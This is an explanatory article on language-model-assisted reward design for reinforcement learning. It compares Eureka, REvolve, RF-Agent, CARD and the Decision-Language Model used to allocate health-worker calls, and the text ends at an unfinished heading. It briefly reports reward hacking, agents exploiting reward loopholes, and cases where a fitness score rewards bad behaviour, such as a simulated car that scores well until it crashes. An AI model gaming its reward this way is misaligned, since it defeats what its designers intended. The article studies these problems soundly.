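# Using language model feedback to guide reward design without a scalar fitness function

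## Reward functions, fitness functions and why a fitness function may be missing

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, and a program trained on a slightly wrong rule can behave very badly. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to write these rules as computer code. Most such systems draft many candidate rules, train a program on each, and keep the rule whose program scores best on a separate numerical test of success that a person has written. A smaller group of systems has no such test. Instead, a language model reads a record of how the trained programs behave, picks the program that best fits a written instruction, and proposes changes to the reward.

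### A robot and a cabinet door

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tests a system that writes reward code. In one of its 29 tasks, a simulated robot arm should open a cabinet door. At every step, the arm's controller receives 23 numbers that describe the scene and returns 9 numbers that move the arm. The *policy* is the rule that turns the 23 numbers into the 9, and it is usually a neural network. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is a recorded run of the policy.

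An untrained policy acts more or less at random. To improve it, a designer writes a *reward function*, R, which gives the agent a number at every step. For the cabinet, R might be the distance the door has opened minus the distance between the hand and the handle. In a *training run*, a learning algorithm lets the policy act over many steps and adjusts the network so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. The algorithm maximises the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With this R, the arm can learn to reach for the handle first, because moving closer to it raises the reward, and then to pull the door open.

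The *fitness function*, F, for the same task is much cruder. It equals 1 if the door has opened by more than 0.39 in the simulator's units, and 0 otherwise. Training on F directly would be hard because an untrained arm almost never opens the door, so nearly every attempt would score 0 and the algorithm would have little to learn from. The designer therefore uses R to guide each step of learning and F to measure whether the finished policy does the task.

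### The reward design problem

The idea of treating the choice of R as an optimisation problem in its own right comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* In the form that Ma and colleagues give it, a reward design problem has four parts, (M, 𝓡, A, F):

- M is the world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule by which an action leads from one state to the next.
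- 𝓡 is the space of reward functions from which the designer may choose.
- A is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function R and returns the policy A(R) that it has trained in M.
- F takes a policy and returns one number.

The goal is to find the R in 𝓡 that maximizes F(A(R)). Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that this involves two nested searches. The algorithm searches for a policy that earns a lot of R, and the designer searches for an R whose policy earns a lot of F. Each step of the designer's outer search requires at least one full training run. Their original F was also broader than Ma's. It averaged over a range of environments and scored the agent's entire history, including its poor early performance, so a reward had lower fitness if the agent learned slowly from it.

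In the 2009 experiments, the best R did not look like F. A simulated creature lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry again one step after eating, it can become thirsty at any step with probability 0.1, and it cannot eat while thirsty. F counts the steps on which the creature is not hungry. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding only the steps that F counts, with zero for all others, did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for fed and not thirsty. While the creature is hungry, thirst lowers its reward by a further 0.04, although F ignores thirst. The size of that penalty matters a good deal, because some other reward functions made water so attractive that the creature was rarely thirsty and seldom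 ate.

People find this balance hard to strike. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to write a reward for a version of the same grid. Sixteen of them (53%) wrote one that failed to encode the task. One participant chose −1.0 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty and 1.0 for fed and not thirsty. This looks like a sensible ranking of how pleasant each state is, but when the rewards are added up over time, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. Participants could see a live graph of the true performance metric, but it probably helped less than it might have because each training run placed the food and water at random. When the two lay in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30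 rewards were valid, and the flaws appeared in the harder layouts.

So reading a reward function is a poor way to assess it. The same reward function can also succeed or fail depending on the settings of the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance of the policies they produced, and the ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A designer also can't compare candidates by how much reward each one earns, because each candidate sets its own scale. For example, doubling all the numbers in R doubles the total without changing the best behaviour. A person or an automated evaluator therefore has to examine the trained policy.

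### How designers do it by hand

In practice, people mostly evaluate reward functions by watching the agent. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the previous year, and 22 of them (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. Asked how they evaluated their attempts, with multiple answers allowed, 18 said they viewed the agent's behaviour after training, 12 viewed it during training, and 15 plotted some performance metric, so at least nine evidently did not plot one.

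Ma and colleagues also cite this survey as showing that 89% of practitioners call their own rewards sub-optimal. The survey asked whether respondents had observed suboptimal behaviour after training, and 4 of the 24 said no, which leaves 20, or 83%. The 89% may come from counting ticked answers instead of people, since 31 of the 35 ticked answers reported a problem. Either way, most designers had seen their reward go wrong at least once. Seven had seen *reward hacking*, in which the agent exploits a loophole to earn a high reward without doing what the designer intended.

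### What a fitness function contributes to a search

A program that searches for rewards automatically cannot judge a policy by glancing at a video, as those practitioners did, so it uses F instead. The most obvious use of F is to select among candidate rewards. Eureka, the system of Ma and colleagues, drafts 16 candidates in a round, trains a policy on each, and builds the next round on the one with the highest F. Because F scores can be compared across rounds, the program can also check whether a revision helped and keep the old reward if it did not. The program can also use F to decide when to stop, for instance once the score reaches a target or no longer rises, though Eureka runs for a fixed number of rounds.

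F does not show why a policy scored as it did. An arm that never touches the cabinet scores 0, and so does an arm that pulls the door to 0.38 and lets go. The first policy may need a stronger incentive to reach for the handle, while the second already reaches it and needs an incentive to keep pulling. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score alone offers "no useful information on why a reward function works or not", so their system also gives the language model a log of how each component of the reward changed during training.

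Without F, the search needs a *judge*, a model or person that decides which trained policy best fits the instruction. The judge works from an *outcome report*, which may be a table of results, a log, a trajectory or a video. A language model can also write a *diagnosis* of what the policy does wrong and what in the reward may have caused it. The step in which the model reads the report and then selects or rewrites a reward is called *reflection*. Diagnosis is the main advantage of this arrangement, because F doesn't explain what went wrong even when it is available. The weakness is that picking the best policy in each round doesn't show whether this round's winner beats last round's. Unless the judge also compares the winners, the search can drift or go backwards without anyone noticing.

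### Why the number may not exist

The fitness function F is easy to write for many laboratory tasks. Nearly all of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks in Eureka's benchmark have a one-line fitness function, typically a threshold on a distance or an angle. F is usually easier to write than the reward function R because F only has to detect success, whereas R has to guide an unskilled learner towards it. The case for doing without F therefore depends on tasks where F is not easier to write.

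Some goals are too vague to compute. People understand a request for fairness, cooperation, or good sportsmanship in a racing game, but no variable in the simulator corresponds to these words. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as a gap between a model's grasp of the task and a reward that the environment can evaluate. In its example, "keep the object stable" could refer to the object's orientation, contact forces, visible motion, or some mixture of them. Anyone writing a formula for stability has to choose one of these readings in advance.

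In other cases, a skilled observer could score the behaviour, but only by watching it. One Eureka run of five rounds with 16 candidates each yields up to 80 policies, so scoring them all would take a lot of an expert's time for a single task.

For some tasks, F is as hard to write as R. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of folding cloth, where a reward function would have to track many points on the fabric, and the relevant points change from one fold to another. The paper's argument is about rewards, but a test of whether the cloth was folded properly would need much the same measurements. Booth and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that their study used a toy world in which the true metric was easy to state, and that in many settings stating it is a hard problem in itself.

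Even when F exists, it may measure the wrong thing. One of the two-handed tasks is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but its fitness function checks only that the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, not whether any water comes out. For a simulated humanoid whose task is to run as fast as possible, F is the distance gained at each step. Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words what to correct in the humanoid's running, in place of the automatic feedback, and then showed 20 other people videos of the resulting gait beside the gait from the best score-guided reward. A large majority preferred the gait that came from the verbal feedback, although it was a bit slower. One small study of one behaviour cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that a reward can do better on F and still produce behaviour that people like less.

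### Missing during the search, or missing at the end

"No fitness function" can mean that the search chooses and revises rewards without using F, or that nobody has an F to grade the final policy with. Most papers in this area make only the first claim. They take a task for which F exists, run the search without it, and then use F to measure how well the search did.

The design is reasonable, since readers need a measure of success to tell a good judge from a bad one. But it means that more of the evidence comes from tasks where success is easy to compute, and the method is least needed there. Picking the right cabinet-opening policy is an easier test for a judge than picking the more sporting racing driver. For goals like sporting driving, people generally have to do the final evaluation, as they did with the humanoid videos.

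Hiding F also requires care in how results are reported. For each final training run, Ma and colleagues report the highest task score among 10 saved versions of the policy. This is an ordinary convention for a score-guided method, and they don't claim to work without F in their main experiments. In a system that does claim to work without F, the same convention would reintroduce it, because picking the best of the ten versions by task score is a selection step.

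### Models that act as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model can also be the source of the reward itself. In their survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025) distinguish models that write the code of a reward function from models that serve as a reward model or help to train one. A reward model outputs the reward as a number.

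*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of using a language model as the reward function. A user describes the desired behaviour in ordinary language, and a GPT model evaluates what the agent did and returns the reward. This suits goals that are easier to put into words than into formulas. The drawbacks, according to the 2026 review, are that training may require frequent calls to the model and that someone has to translate the agent's behaviour into text the model can interpret.

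RL-VLM-F avoids the translation by using a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text. While the policy trains, the system stores pictures of what the agent sees. From time to time it draws pairs of pictures at random and asks the VLM which of the two better achieves the goal. The model first writes a free-form comparison and then, in a second query, turns that comparison into a label: first image, second image, or no discernible difference. The system discards pairs with no discernible difference and uses the rest to fit a small reward network r. For two images s₀ and s₁, the network's probability that s₁ is the better one is

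exp r(s₁) / (exp r(s₀) + exp r(s₁)),

and training adjusts r so that these probabilities agree with the VLM's labels. The policy then learns from r, produces new pictures, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues ask for comparisons because direct requests for a score tend to produce noisy and inconsistent numbers, a finding that bears on any system with a model as judge.

Like systems in which a model judges finished policies and revises reward code, both methods replace a formula with a model's judgement and need no fitness function to choose among candidate rewards, but the model's mistakes have different effects. In the code-revising systems, a wrong verdict sends one round of the search in a bad direction, and the resulting reward is still a few dozen lines that a person can read. When the model's preferences become the reward, the learning algorithm maximises them, errors included,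 for the whole training run, so a policy that finds a pose that the VLM wrongly rates highly is rewarded for holding it.

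## Eureka: searching for rewards with a numerical score

Eureka is the usual baseline for automated reward design. It is also useful for studying what a fitness function, F, does in a search, because Eureka uses F at several points and Ma and colleagues removed other parts of the system to test their contribution.

### The search loop

The search begins with a short task description, such as "To open the cabinet door", and the source code of the simulated environment. A script trims the code to the part that computes the agent's observations, which keeps the prompt short and gives GPT-4 the names of the variables it may use, such as the position of the gripper. The rest of the prompt consists of generic instructions to write a Python function that returns the total reward and the value of each component, so that the system can later track the components separately.

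One of the rewards that Eureka found for the cabinet has three components:

R = 1/(1 + 20d) + exp(−20(d₁ + d₂)) + exp(20x)

Here d is the distance from the gripper to the handle, d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the two fingers to the handle, and x is how far the door has opened. The two distance components are worth at most 1 each and reward moving the hand to the handle. The opening component is worth 1 when the door is shut and about 2,400 at the opening of 0.39 that counts as success, so it soon outweighs the other components once the door starts to move.

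GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently in each round. Some may crash, but if each fails with probability p, all 16 fail with probability p¹⁶, which is under 3% even when p is 0.8. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 functions ran.

Eureka then trains a policy on each working candidate with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Candidate k gets the score sₖ = F(A(Rₖ)), and Eureka selects the candidate with the highest score in the round. Each candidate has only one training run at this stage, so a lucky run can determine which candidate is selected.

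The system compiles a log for the winner, with about ten values of each reward component taken at regular intervals during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum. The log includes the same figures for F and for episode length. The prompt then gives general advice. If the success rate stays near zero, "you must rewrite the entire reward function". If a component's values barely change, "RL is not able to optimize this component as it is written", and the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model must rescale it.

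GPT-4 receives the winning reward and its log and writes 16 revised versions for the next round. It does not receive the history of earlier rounds. Each run lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues made five independent runs for each task because a single run may settle on a mediocre reward.

Each round builds on the highest-scoring reward from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The system separately stores the best reward so far and replaces it only when a new one scores higher.

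### Two edits and their explanations

In the humanoid task, where F is the distance gained per step, the winner of the second round had the reward

exp(v) + exp(h),

where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. According to the log, the speed component climbed from 1.05 to 204 over training, while the posture component stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. GPT-4 concluded that posture had "little impact on the learning process" and wrote a new reward:

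exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(‖a‖/5),

where ‖a‖ is the size of the agent's actions, so the last component discourages wasted effort. At the speed and height that the old policy had reached, the speed component drops from about 204 to about 3, and the posture component from about 3.3 to 1.1. The two are now much closer in size. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

It is hard to tell which change helped, because the edit introduced the rescaling and the effort penalty together and the new reward was the best of a batch.

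Another example in the paper shows that an edit can succeed even when its explanation is wrong. In a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. Its code subtracts exp(−10(ω − 5)) whenever the object's angular speed ω exceeds 5. The penalty is close to 1 just above that threshold, but it falls to 0.007 at a speed of 5.5 and keeps shrinking, so an object that spins very fast is barely penalized. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

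A search guided by F can tolerate such mistakes because it tests the trained policy and doesn't use the model's explanation of why a revision should work. A system that relied on that explanation could easily miss them.

### Results on 29 tasks

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Nine of the tasks, including the humanoid and the cabinet, came with the IsaacGym simulator, and the other 20 were two-handed manipulation tasks. On 83% of the tasks, Eureka's rewards outperformed those that the benchmarks' designers had written by hand, and the average normalised improvement was 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because it corresponds to 24 tasks, and the more detailed results show that Eureka either beat or matched the designers' reward on 24.

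The normalised score for a task is

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

where each word stands for the F score of a policy, and the "Sparse" policy trains directly on F. A score of 1 means that Eureka matched the expert. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few outliers would otherwise have dominated. The cabinet reward above scored 11.98.

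The learning algorithm's settings suited the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage in the comparison. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its reward from up to 400 candidates per task using F, which then decided the comparison.

Many of the successful rewards had little in common with the experts'. Over the same training data, the cabinet reward had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward, so one tended to be high when the other was low. The correlation was generally lower on harder tasks. Selecting candidates for their resemblance to the experts' rewards might have eliminated some of the best ones.

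### What the component log adds

Ma and colleagues tested the value of the log by removing the component values, leaving GPT-4 with only the snapshots of F. The average normalised score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks with many state variables. Both versions used F to select the best candidates, so the difference came from the text given to GPT-4 before it revised the reward. A text report can therefore add useful information even when a reliable score is available.

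But this report only listed numbers about the training process and didn't describe how the policy behaved. The experiment therefore supports giving a language model more detail for its revisions, but it doesn't show whether the model could have picked the winning rewards itself.

The other ablation tested whether revising rewards is better than drawing more first drafts. A single round of 32 drafts did worse than two rounds of 16 on both groups of tasks, which is good evidence that revision helps, since the budgets were equal. Ma and colleagues also call their evolutionary search "indispensable" for the final performance, but supporting that claim would require a comparison with 80 first drafts, the budget of a full five-round run.

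### People in place of the fitness function

When Ma and colleagues had a person write the feedback for the humanoid, GPT-4 produced one reward function per round instead of 16, so nobody had to choose among candidates.

The first policy moved with something like a forward squat jump. After the person pointed this out, GPT-4 rewarded alternating leg movements and penalised jumping. The next policy alternated its legs but kept its torso so low that the person called it a duck walk. GPT-4 added rewards for height, and the humanoid began hopping on one foot. The fourth reward penalised uneven use of the legs but left out the earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked GPT-4 to put it back.

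Four short comments and five rewards were enough to produce the gait that most of the 20 viewers, all students from outside the project, preferred to the faster one. In the comments, the person described faults that the distance score could not measure. But there was no stored score to keep later changes from undoing earlier progress, and the lost penalty came back only because the person noticed it was gone.

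Text2Reward (Tianbao Xie and others, 2024) also uses written corrections. According to *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), the method writes one reward program per round, checks whether it improves on the previous one, and repeats. Text2Reward can also write a reward in one pass with no human involvement. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the iterative version needs a person to analyse the agent's trajectories to improve the reward.

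REvolve asks people for a score as well as comments. Evaluators watch pairs of video clips from different policies, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. The system turns these choices into ratings with the Elo method from chess. Every policy starts at 1500. When policy A, with rating σ_A, meets policy B, with rating σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)),

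and A's new rating is σ_A + 32(f − E_A), where f is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the two start level, the winner gains 16 points. If a policy rated 1400 beats one rated 1600, it gains about 24, while the favourite would have gained only about 8.

The evaluators also compare policies from different generations, and the system updates all the ratings after each generation, so the search can detect when a new batch is worse than an old one.

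Hazra and colleagues ran the search for seven generations of 16 rewards. Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round, whereas REvolve keeps a population of rewards in 13 groups and admits a new one if its rating is at least the average of its group. GPT-4 creates new rewards either by changing one component of a parent or by combining components from two parents. It also receives the evaluators' comments, which they enter by ticking boxes. In one example, the evaluators were happy with a car's lane keeping but not with the smoothness of its steering. GPT-4 then squared the steering variation in the reward, which penalized small corrections less and erratic movements more.

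The experiments covered driving in a simulated town, humanoid running, and a robot hand that opens a door. Hazra and colleagues ran both REvolve and Eureka with human feedback, and also with an automatic version that used a handwritten F and the component log. A fresh group of evaluators then compared the best policies:

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
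| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

With either search method, human feedback led to higher ratings than automatic feedback on all three tasks. It also led to better results on the handwritten F. For example, the best humanoid from REvolve had an average speed of 5.67 with human feedback and 4.71 with automatic feedback, although only the automatic version was searching for a higher F. However, there were only two random seeds. GPT-4 saw the component log in both versions of REvolve, but only the human version added comments, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the comments from that of the human ratings.

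The driving results also show that a reasonable-looking F can be misleading. In a test environment with heavier traffic, a car trained on REvolve's reward scored 0.68, not far below the human driver's 0.75. But the human drove for all 1,000 steps, while the car lasted an average of 135. F mostly measures speed and distance from the intended path, and a car can do well on both until shortly before it crashes.

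The main drawback of human feedback is the effort it takes. Ten evaluators judged 20 pairs each in every generation, for a total of 1,400 comparisons in one search. Watching the two clips in each pair one after the other would take about 27 hours in total. Twice as many candidates would need about twice as many comparisons to rate each one equally well, whereas a formula can score extra policies with almost no added effort. People also have to be available each time a generation finishes training, which took about 50 hours in the driving task. The humanoid experiment with Eureka required less effort because it trained only one candidate per round, but it therefore could not select the best of several candidates. Ma and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could watch the videos and write the feedback instead.

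### Better searches that still use a score

Other researchers have kept F and tried to make the search more efficient. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, argue that Eureka and REvolve make poor use of past attempts. Their system stores every reward in a tree, together with the idea behind it, its score and its training log. Each branch is a series of revisions. To decide which reward to revise next, the system starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

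Q + λ(√(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v).

Q is a normalised value based on the F scores of the reward and its descendants, and N counts visits. The square root is larger for rarely visited branches. The weight λ shrinks over time, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on what has worked. When the system reaches a reward to revise, it prompts the language model for one of several kinds of change, such as adding a component, adjusting the weights, borrowing from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, or trying something deliberately different.

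The term v comes from the language model, which considers how an expert would do the task and estimates how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. Gao and colleagues added this because early rewards for hard tasks often score close to zero, so F gives little indication of which is more promising. The model's role as judge is limited, since F still determines Q and the choice of high-scoring rewards.

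RF-Agent did well on 17 control tasks. On the seven from IsaacGym, with 80 candidates per task and GPT-4o as the language model, its average normalised score was 2.68, compared with 2.00 for Eureka. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 1.70 and 0.63. The normalised scores have no cap, and the cabinet task strongly affects the averages. On that task, the expert reward succeeded 11% of the time and RF-Agent's 79%, which gives RF-Agent a normalised score of almost 11. Without the cabinet, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19 for GPT-4o, and about 1.25 and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. RF-Agent's tree search still leads, but by much less with the stronger model. RF-Agent also had a clear advantage on the ten two-handed tasks, where each method could try 512 candidates.

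Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, focus on a different weakness. They separate the choice of reward components from the choice of weights, and argue that language models are good at the former and poor at the latter. In their system the language model proposes the components, and Bayesian optimisation sets the weights. This method fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the weights, using the training runs so far, and then tries the weights with the greatest expected improvement over the best score y*:

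EI(θ) = E[max(0, f(θ) − y*)],

where θ is a set of weights and f(θ) is the score after training with them. The system also saves some training runs by comparing the drafts beforehand. It gives each component an uncertainty of 1 minus the share of drafts that contain a nearly identical component. It drops redundant drafts and spends more runs on tuning those with unusual components. This screening needs no F, but the tuning of the weights depends on it entirely.

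Across 35 tasks, the system needed about 52% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best performance. With the same number of runs, its success rate on the two-handed tasks was 67.5%, compared with 46.6% for Eureka. When Yang and colleagues had a language model set the weights in place of Bayesian optimisation, the results were worse.

They also found that Eureka's performance got worse during the search in 23% of the IsaacGym tasks. In three quarters of those cases, DeepSeek-V3, which they used in place of GPT-4, had changed only the reward weights. In one task it kept cycling through a small set of values. A judge that only ranked the current round's candidates could miss this kind of drift. Bayesian optimisation of this kind needs a numerical score, so without one the language model would have to set the weights itself.

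CARD, the system of Sun and colleagues, comes closer to doing without a fitness function. It trains a policy on its first reward and saves the trajectories, which the environment labels as successes or failures. When the language model revises the reward, CARD applies the new formula to the saved trajectories before any further training. The reward passes if every successful trajectory earns more per step than every failed one:

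min over successes of (average reward per step) > max over failures of (average reward per step).

The average matters because episodes often end as soon as the agent succeeds. Suppose a successful episode earns 0.8 a step for 100 steps and a failed one earns 0.5 a step for 500. The failed episode has the larger total, 250 against 80, but the successful one has the larger average. CARD accepts a reward if the share of correctly ordered trajectories exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the language model receives examples of the wrong ordering and tries again, which avoids a training run on the rejected reward.

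Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robotic manipulation tasks. On ten of them, its policies matched or outperformed policies trained on expert rewards, even though CARD wrote only one draft per round.

A reward can pass the test and still be poor for learning. The cabinet's F, used as a reward, would order every trajectory correctly, but an untrained arm can learn little from it. The test also needs at least one success to compare with the failures, and early in a hard task there may be none. CARD needs an environment that can label trajectories as successes or failures, though it doesn't need a graded score. For a goal like sporting driving, which has no such labels, a person or a model would first have to rank the trajectories.

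## The Decision-Language Model: choosing rewards from tables of outcomes

The Decision-Language Model (DLM) searches for rewards without using scores, or even the success labels that CARD needs. It trains a policy on each candidate reward and gives a language model a table showing who benefited. The language model then picks the candidate that best fits a written command. Behari, Zhang and colleagues built the system for a public health programme in which a few health workers have to choose which of many mothers to phone (*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, 2024).

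### Sharing a few calls among many mothers

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Some women stop listening, so health workers also make live calls, but there are far more mothers than the workers can reach. ARMMAN already uses software called SAHELI to choose whom to call. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of that project's first five years, reports lasting improvements in engagement and significant improvements in important health behaviours. DLM would let staff redirect the calls with a written command, but Behari and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

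Choosing whom to call is a *restless multi-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing which slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to play. Each mother is an arm, and each call is a pull. A mother's state s is 1 (engaged) if she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The bandit is "restless" because mothers can move between the two states whether or not anyone calls them. A call only changes the probability that they do. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) simulates a similar programme with rounded probabilities, in which a disengaged young mother with a low income and little education has a 20% chance of being engaged at the next step without a call and a 70% chance with one.

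Behari and colleagues simulate 48 mothers at a time, whose states can combine in 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) ways. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) note in *Balancing Act* that solving such problems exactly is intractable. A popular approximation, the Whittle index, estimates how much reward a call to each mother would add, and the mothers with the highest estimates get the calls. DLM uses a related method. It sets a penalty λ for every call and trains a policy with PPO, as Eureka does, to call a mother only if the call adds more than λ to the expected future reward. DLM adjusts λ to keep the calls within the budget.

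The reward function therefore determines who gets the calls. SAHELI's fixed goal is R = s, which gives one point for each engaged mother. Under R = s + s × (oldest), where "oldest" is 1 for mothers in the oldest age group and 0 for the rest, an engaged mother in that group counts for two points. This raises the value of calling her, but it is hard to predict how many extra calls she will get.

The simulation uses anonymised records of 7,668 mothers whom ARMMAN followed for seven weeks in 2022. Behari and colleagues used these records to estimate how likely each mother was to move between states, with and without a call. Only 20% of the mothers had any live contact during the study, so the simulated effect of a call on the other 80% is an extrapolation.

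### From a command to a reward

A search starts with a command such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." It then has six steps:

1. The prompt gives Google's Gemini Pro the command and a list of features that describe each mother, such as her age group, education, language, income and preferred time for calls.
2. Gemini writes two candidate rewards, each a single line of Python.
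3. DLM trains a policy on each candidate for 500 simulated steps.
4. DLM runs the trained policies and compiles an outcome report for each one.
5. Gemini reads the two reports and picks the reward that best fits the command.
6. The winner goes into the next prompt as the best previous attempt, and Gemini writes two new candidates.

The experiments used two rounds, so each search trained four policies. The winner of the second round is the final reward.

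The outcome report covers each group g of mothers, such as those aged 51 to 60 or those who speak Hindi. For each group it gives

P(g) = (engaged states in g) / (all engaged states).

An engaged state is one mother engaged at one step, so a mother engaged at seven of the ten steps in a trial contributes seven engaged states. This report describes what the finished policy achieved and for whom, whereas Eureka's log describes how training went.

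In one search for the command about the oldest mothers, the first candidate reward was 3s + 4s × (aged 31 or over) and the second was 0.1s + 2s × (aged 41 or over). The oldest group, aged 51 to 60, had 28.17% of the engaged states under the first and 31.65% under the second, which Gemini picked.

### Results on 16 commands

Behari and colleagues tested DLM on 16 commands. For each one they wrote a hidden reward, which the search never used, and measured success by how much of it the final policy earned. Each hidden reward has the form 0.1s + 2s × (target group), where s is 1 for an engaged mother. For the command about the oldest mothers, it gives 2.1 for an engaged mother aged 51 to 60 and 0.1 for an engaged mother outside that age group.

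The normalised score is

(policy − random) / (topline − random),

where each word stands for the hidden reward that a policy earns. The random policy calls mothers at random, and the topline policy trains directly on the hidden reward. A score of 1 therefore matches a designer who knows exactly what the command means. Each command had 200 runs, each with its own sample of 48 mothers and its own random starting point for training.

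On average, the old fixed reward scored 0.57. DLM scored 0.87 without reflection, which means using Gemini's first attempt, and 0.93 with it. (The paper's results for individual commands average slightly less, 0.85 and 0.92.) With reflection, DLM scored at least 0.9 on 11 of the 16 commands. These are some of the results:

| Command favours | Old fixed reward | DLM without reflection | DLM with reflection |
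|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest mothers | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Evening calls, registered with an NGO | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| No phone of their own | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| "Technically challenged" | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Low education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Morning calls, registered with an NGO | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Youngest and oldest mothers | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Most of the improvement over the fixed reward came from Gemini's first attempt. Reflection then improved the score significantly on 8 of the 16 commands. It lowered the score on four, and two of those declines look real. The paper tests only for improvement and reports p-values of 0.999 for the command about the youngest and oldest mothers and 0.985 for the one about morning calls, so a test for decline would give about 0.001 and 0.015.

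Behari and colleagues explain that DLM can keep revising a reward that is already about as good as the hidden one. They consider such cases rare and of little practical importance. But the published algorithm makes them more likely than they need to be, because Gemini never compares the winners of different rounds. Each winner already has an outcome report, so one more question asking Gemini to compare them could guard against this.

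DLM has also done well in a larger simulation. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, ran it with Gemini 2.0 on 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. Its policies scored an average of 6,073 on the hidden reward, compared with 5,905 for the best version of a much smaller language model that they had fine-tuned to write a reward in one pass. But the small model can run without sending data to an outside company, and it takes the same time to write a reward however many mothers there are, while DLM's running time grows in proportion to their number. Kim and colleagues did not run DLM without reflection, so their result doesn't show how much reflection contributed.

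### How much the tables contribute

The experiment does not show how much of the rise from 0.87 to 0.93 comes from Gemini's reading of the tables. In the second round, Gemini sees one of its earlier rewards and has to write a new one, which might help even if DLM had chosen the earlier reward at random. A version that picks a winner at random in each round would separate the two effects, but Behari and colleagues did not include one.

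The Decision-Language Model paper describes the selection as relying only on simulated outcomes, but its printed selection prompts also show Gemini the code of each reward next to its table. In the search for the oldest mothers, the first candidate reward also favoured mothers in their thirties, and the second did not. Gemini could have made the same choice from the two lines of code alone.

The prompt for writing rewards also gives away a good deal. It includes a worked example for another command, about mothers who are both older and rich, and the model answer is

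0.1s + 2s × (oldest and richest).

The example has the same form and the same two weights as all 16 hidden rewards, so Gemini only has to replace the group in the example with the right one to match a hidden reward exactly. The winning candidate for the oldest mothers kept both weights. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that DLM can find good weights by itself.

An experiment in the paper's appendix casts more doubt on the benefit of reflection. Behari and colleagues repeated the test with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, and report that this did not significantly improve the results. In their figures, the gain from reflection also almost disappeared. The average score over the 16 commands was 0.829 without reflection and 0.845 with it, and reflection raised the score on eight commands and lowered it on seven. If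 the tables reliably helped Gemini choose, changing the prompting style should not have made so much difference.

### Right and wrong features

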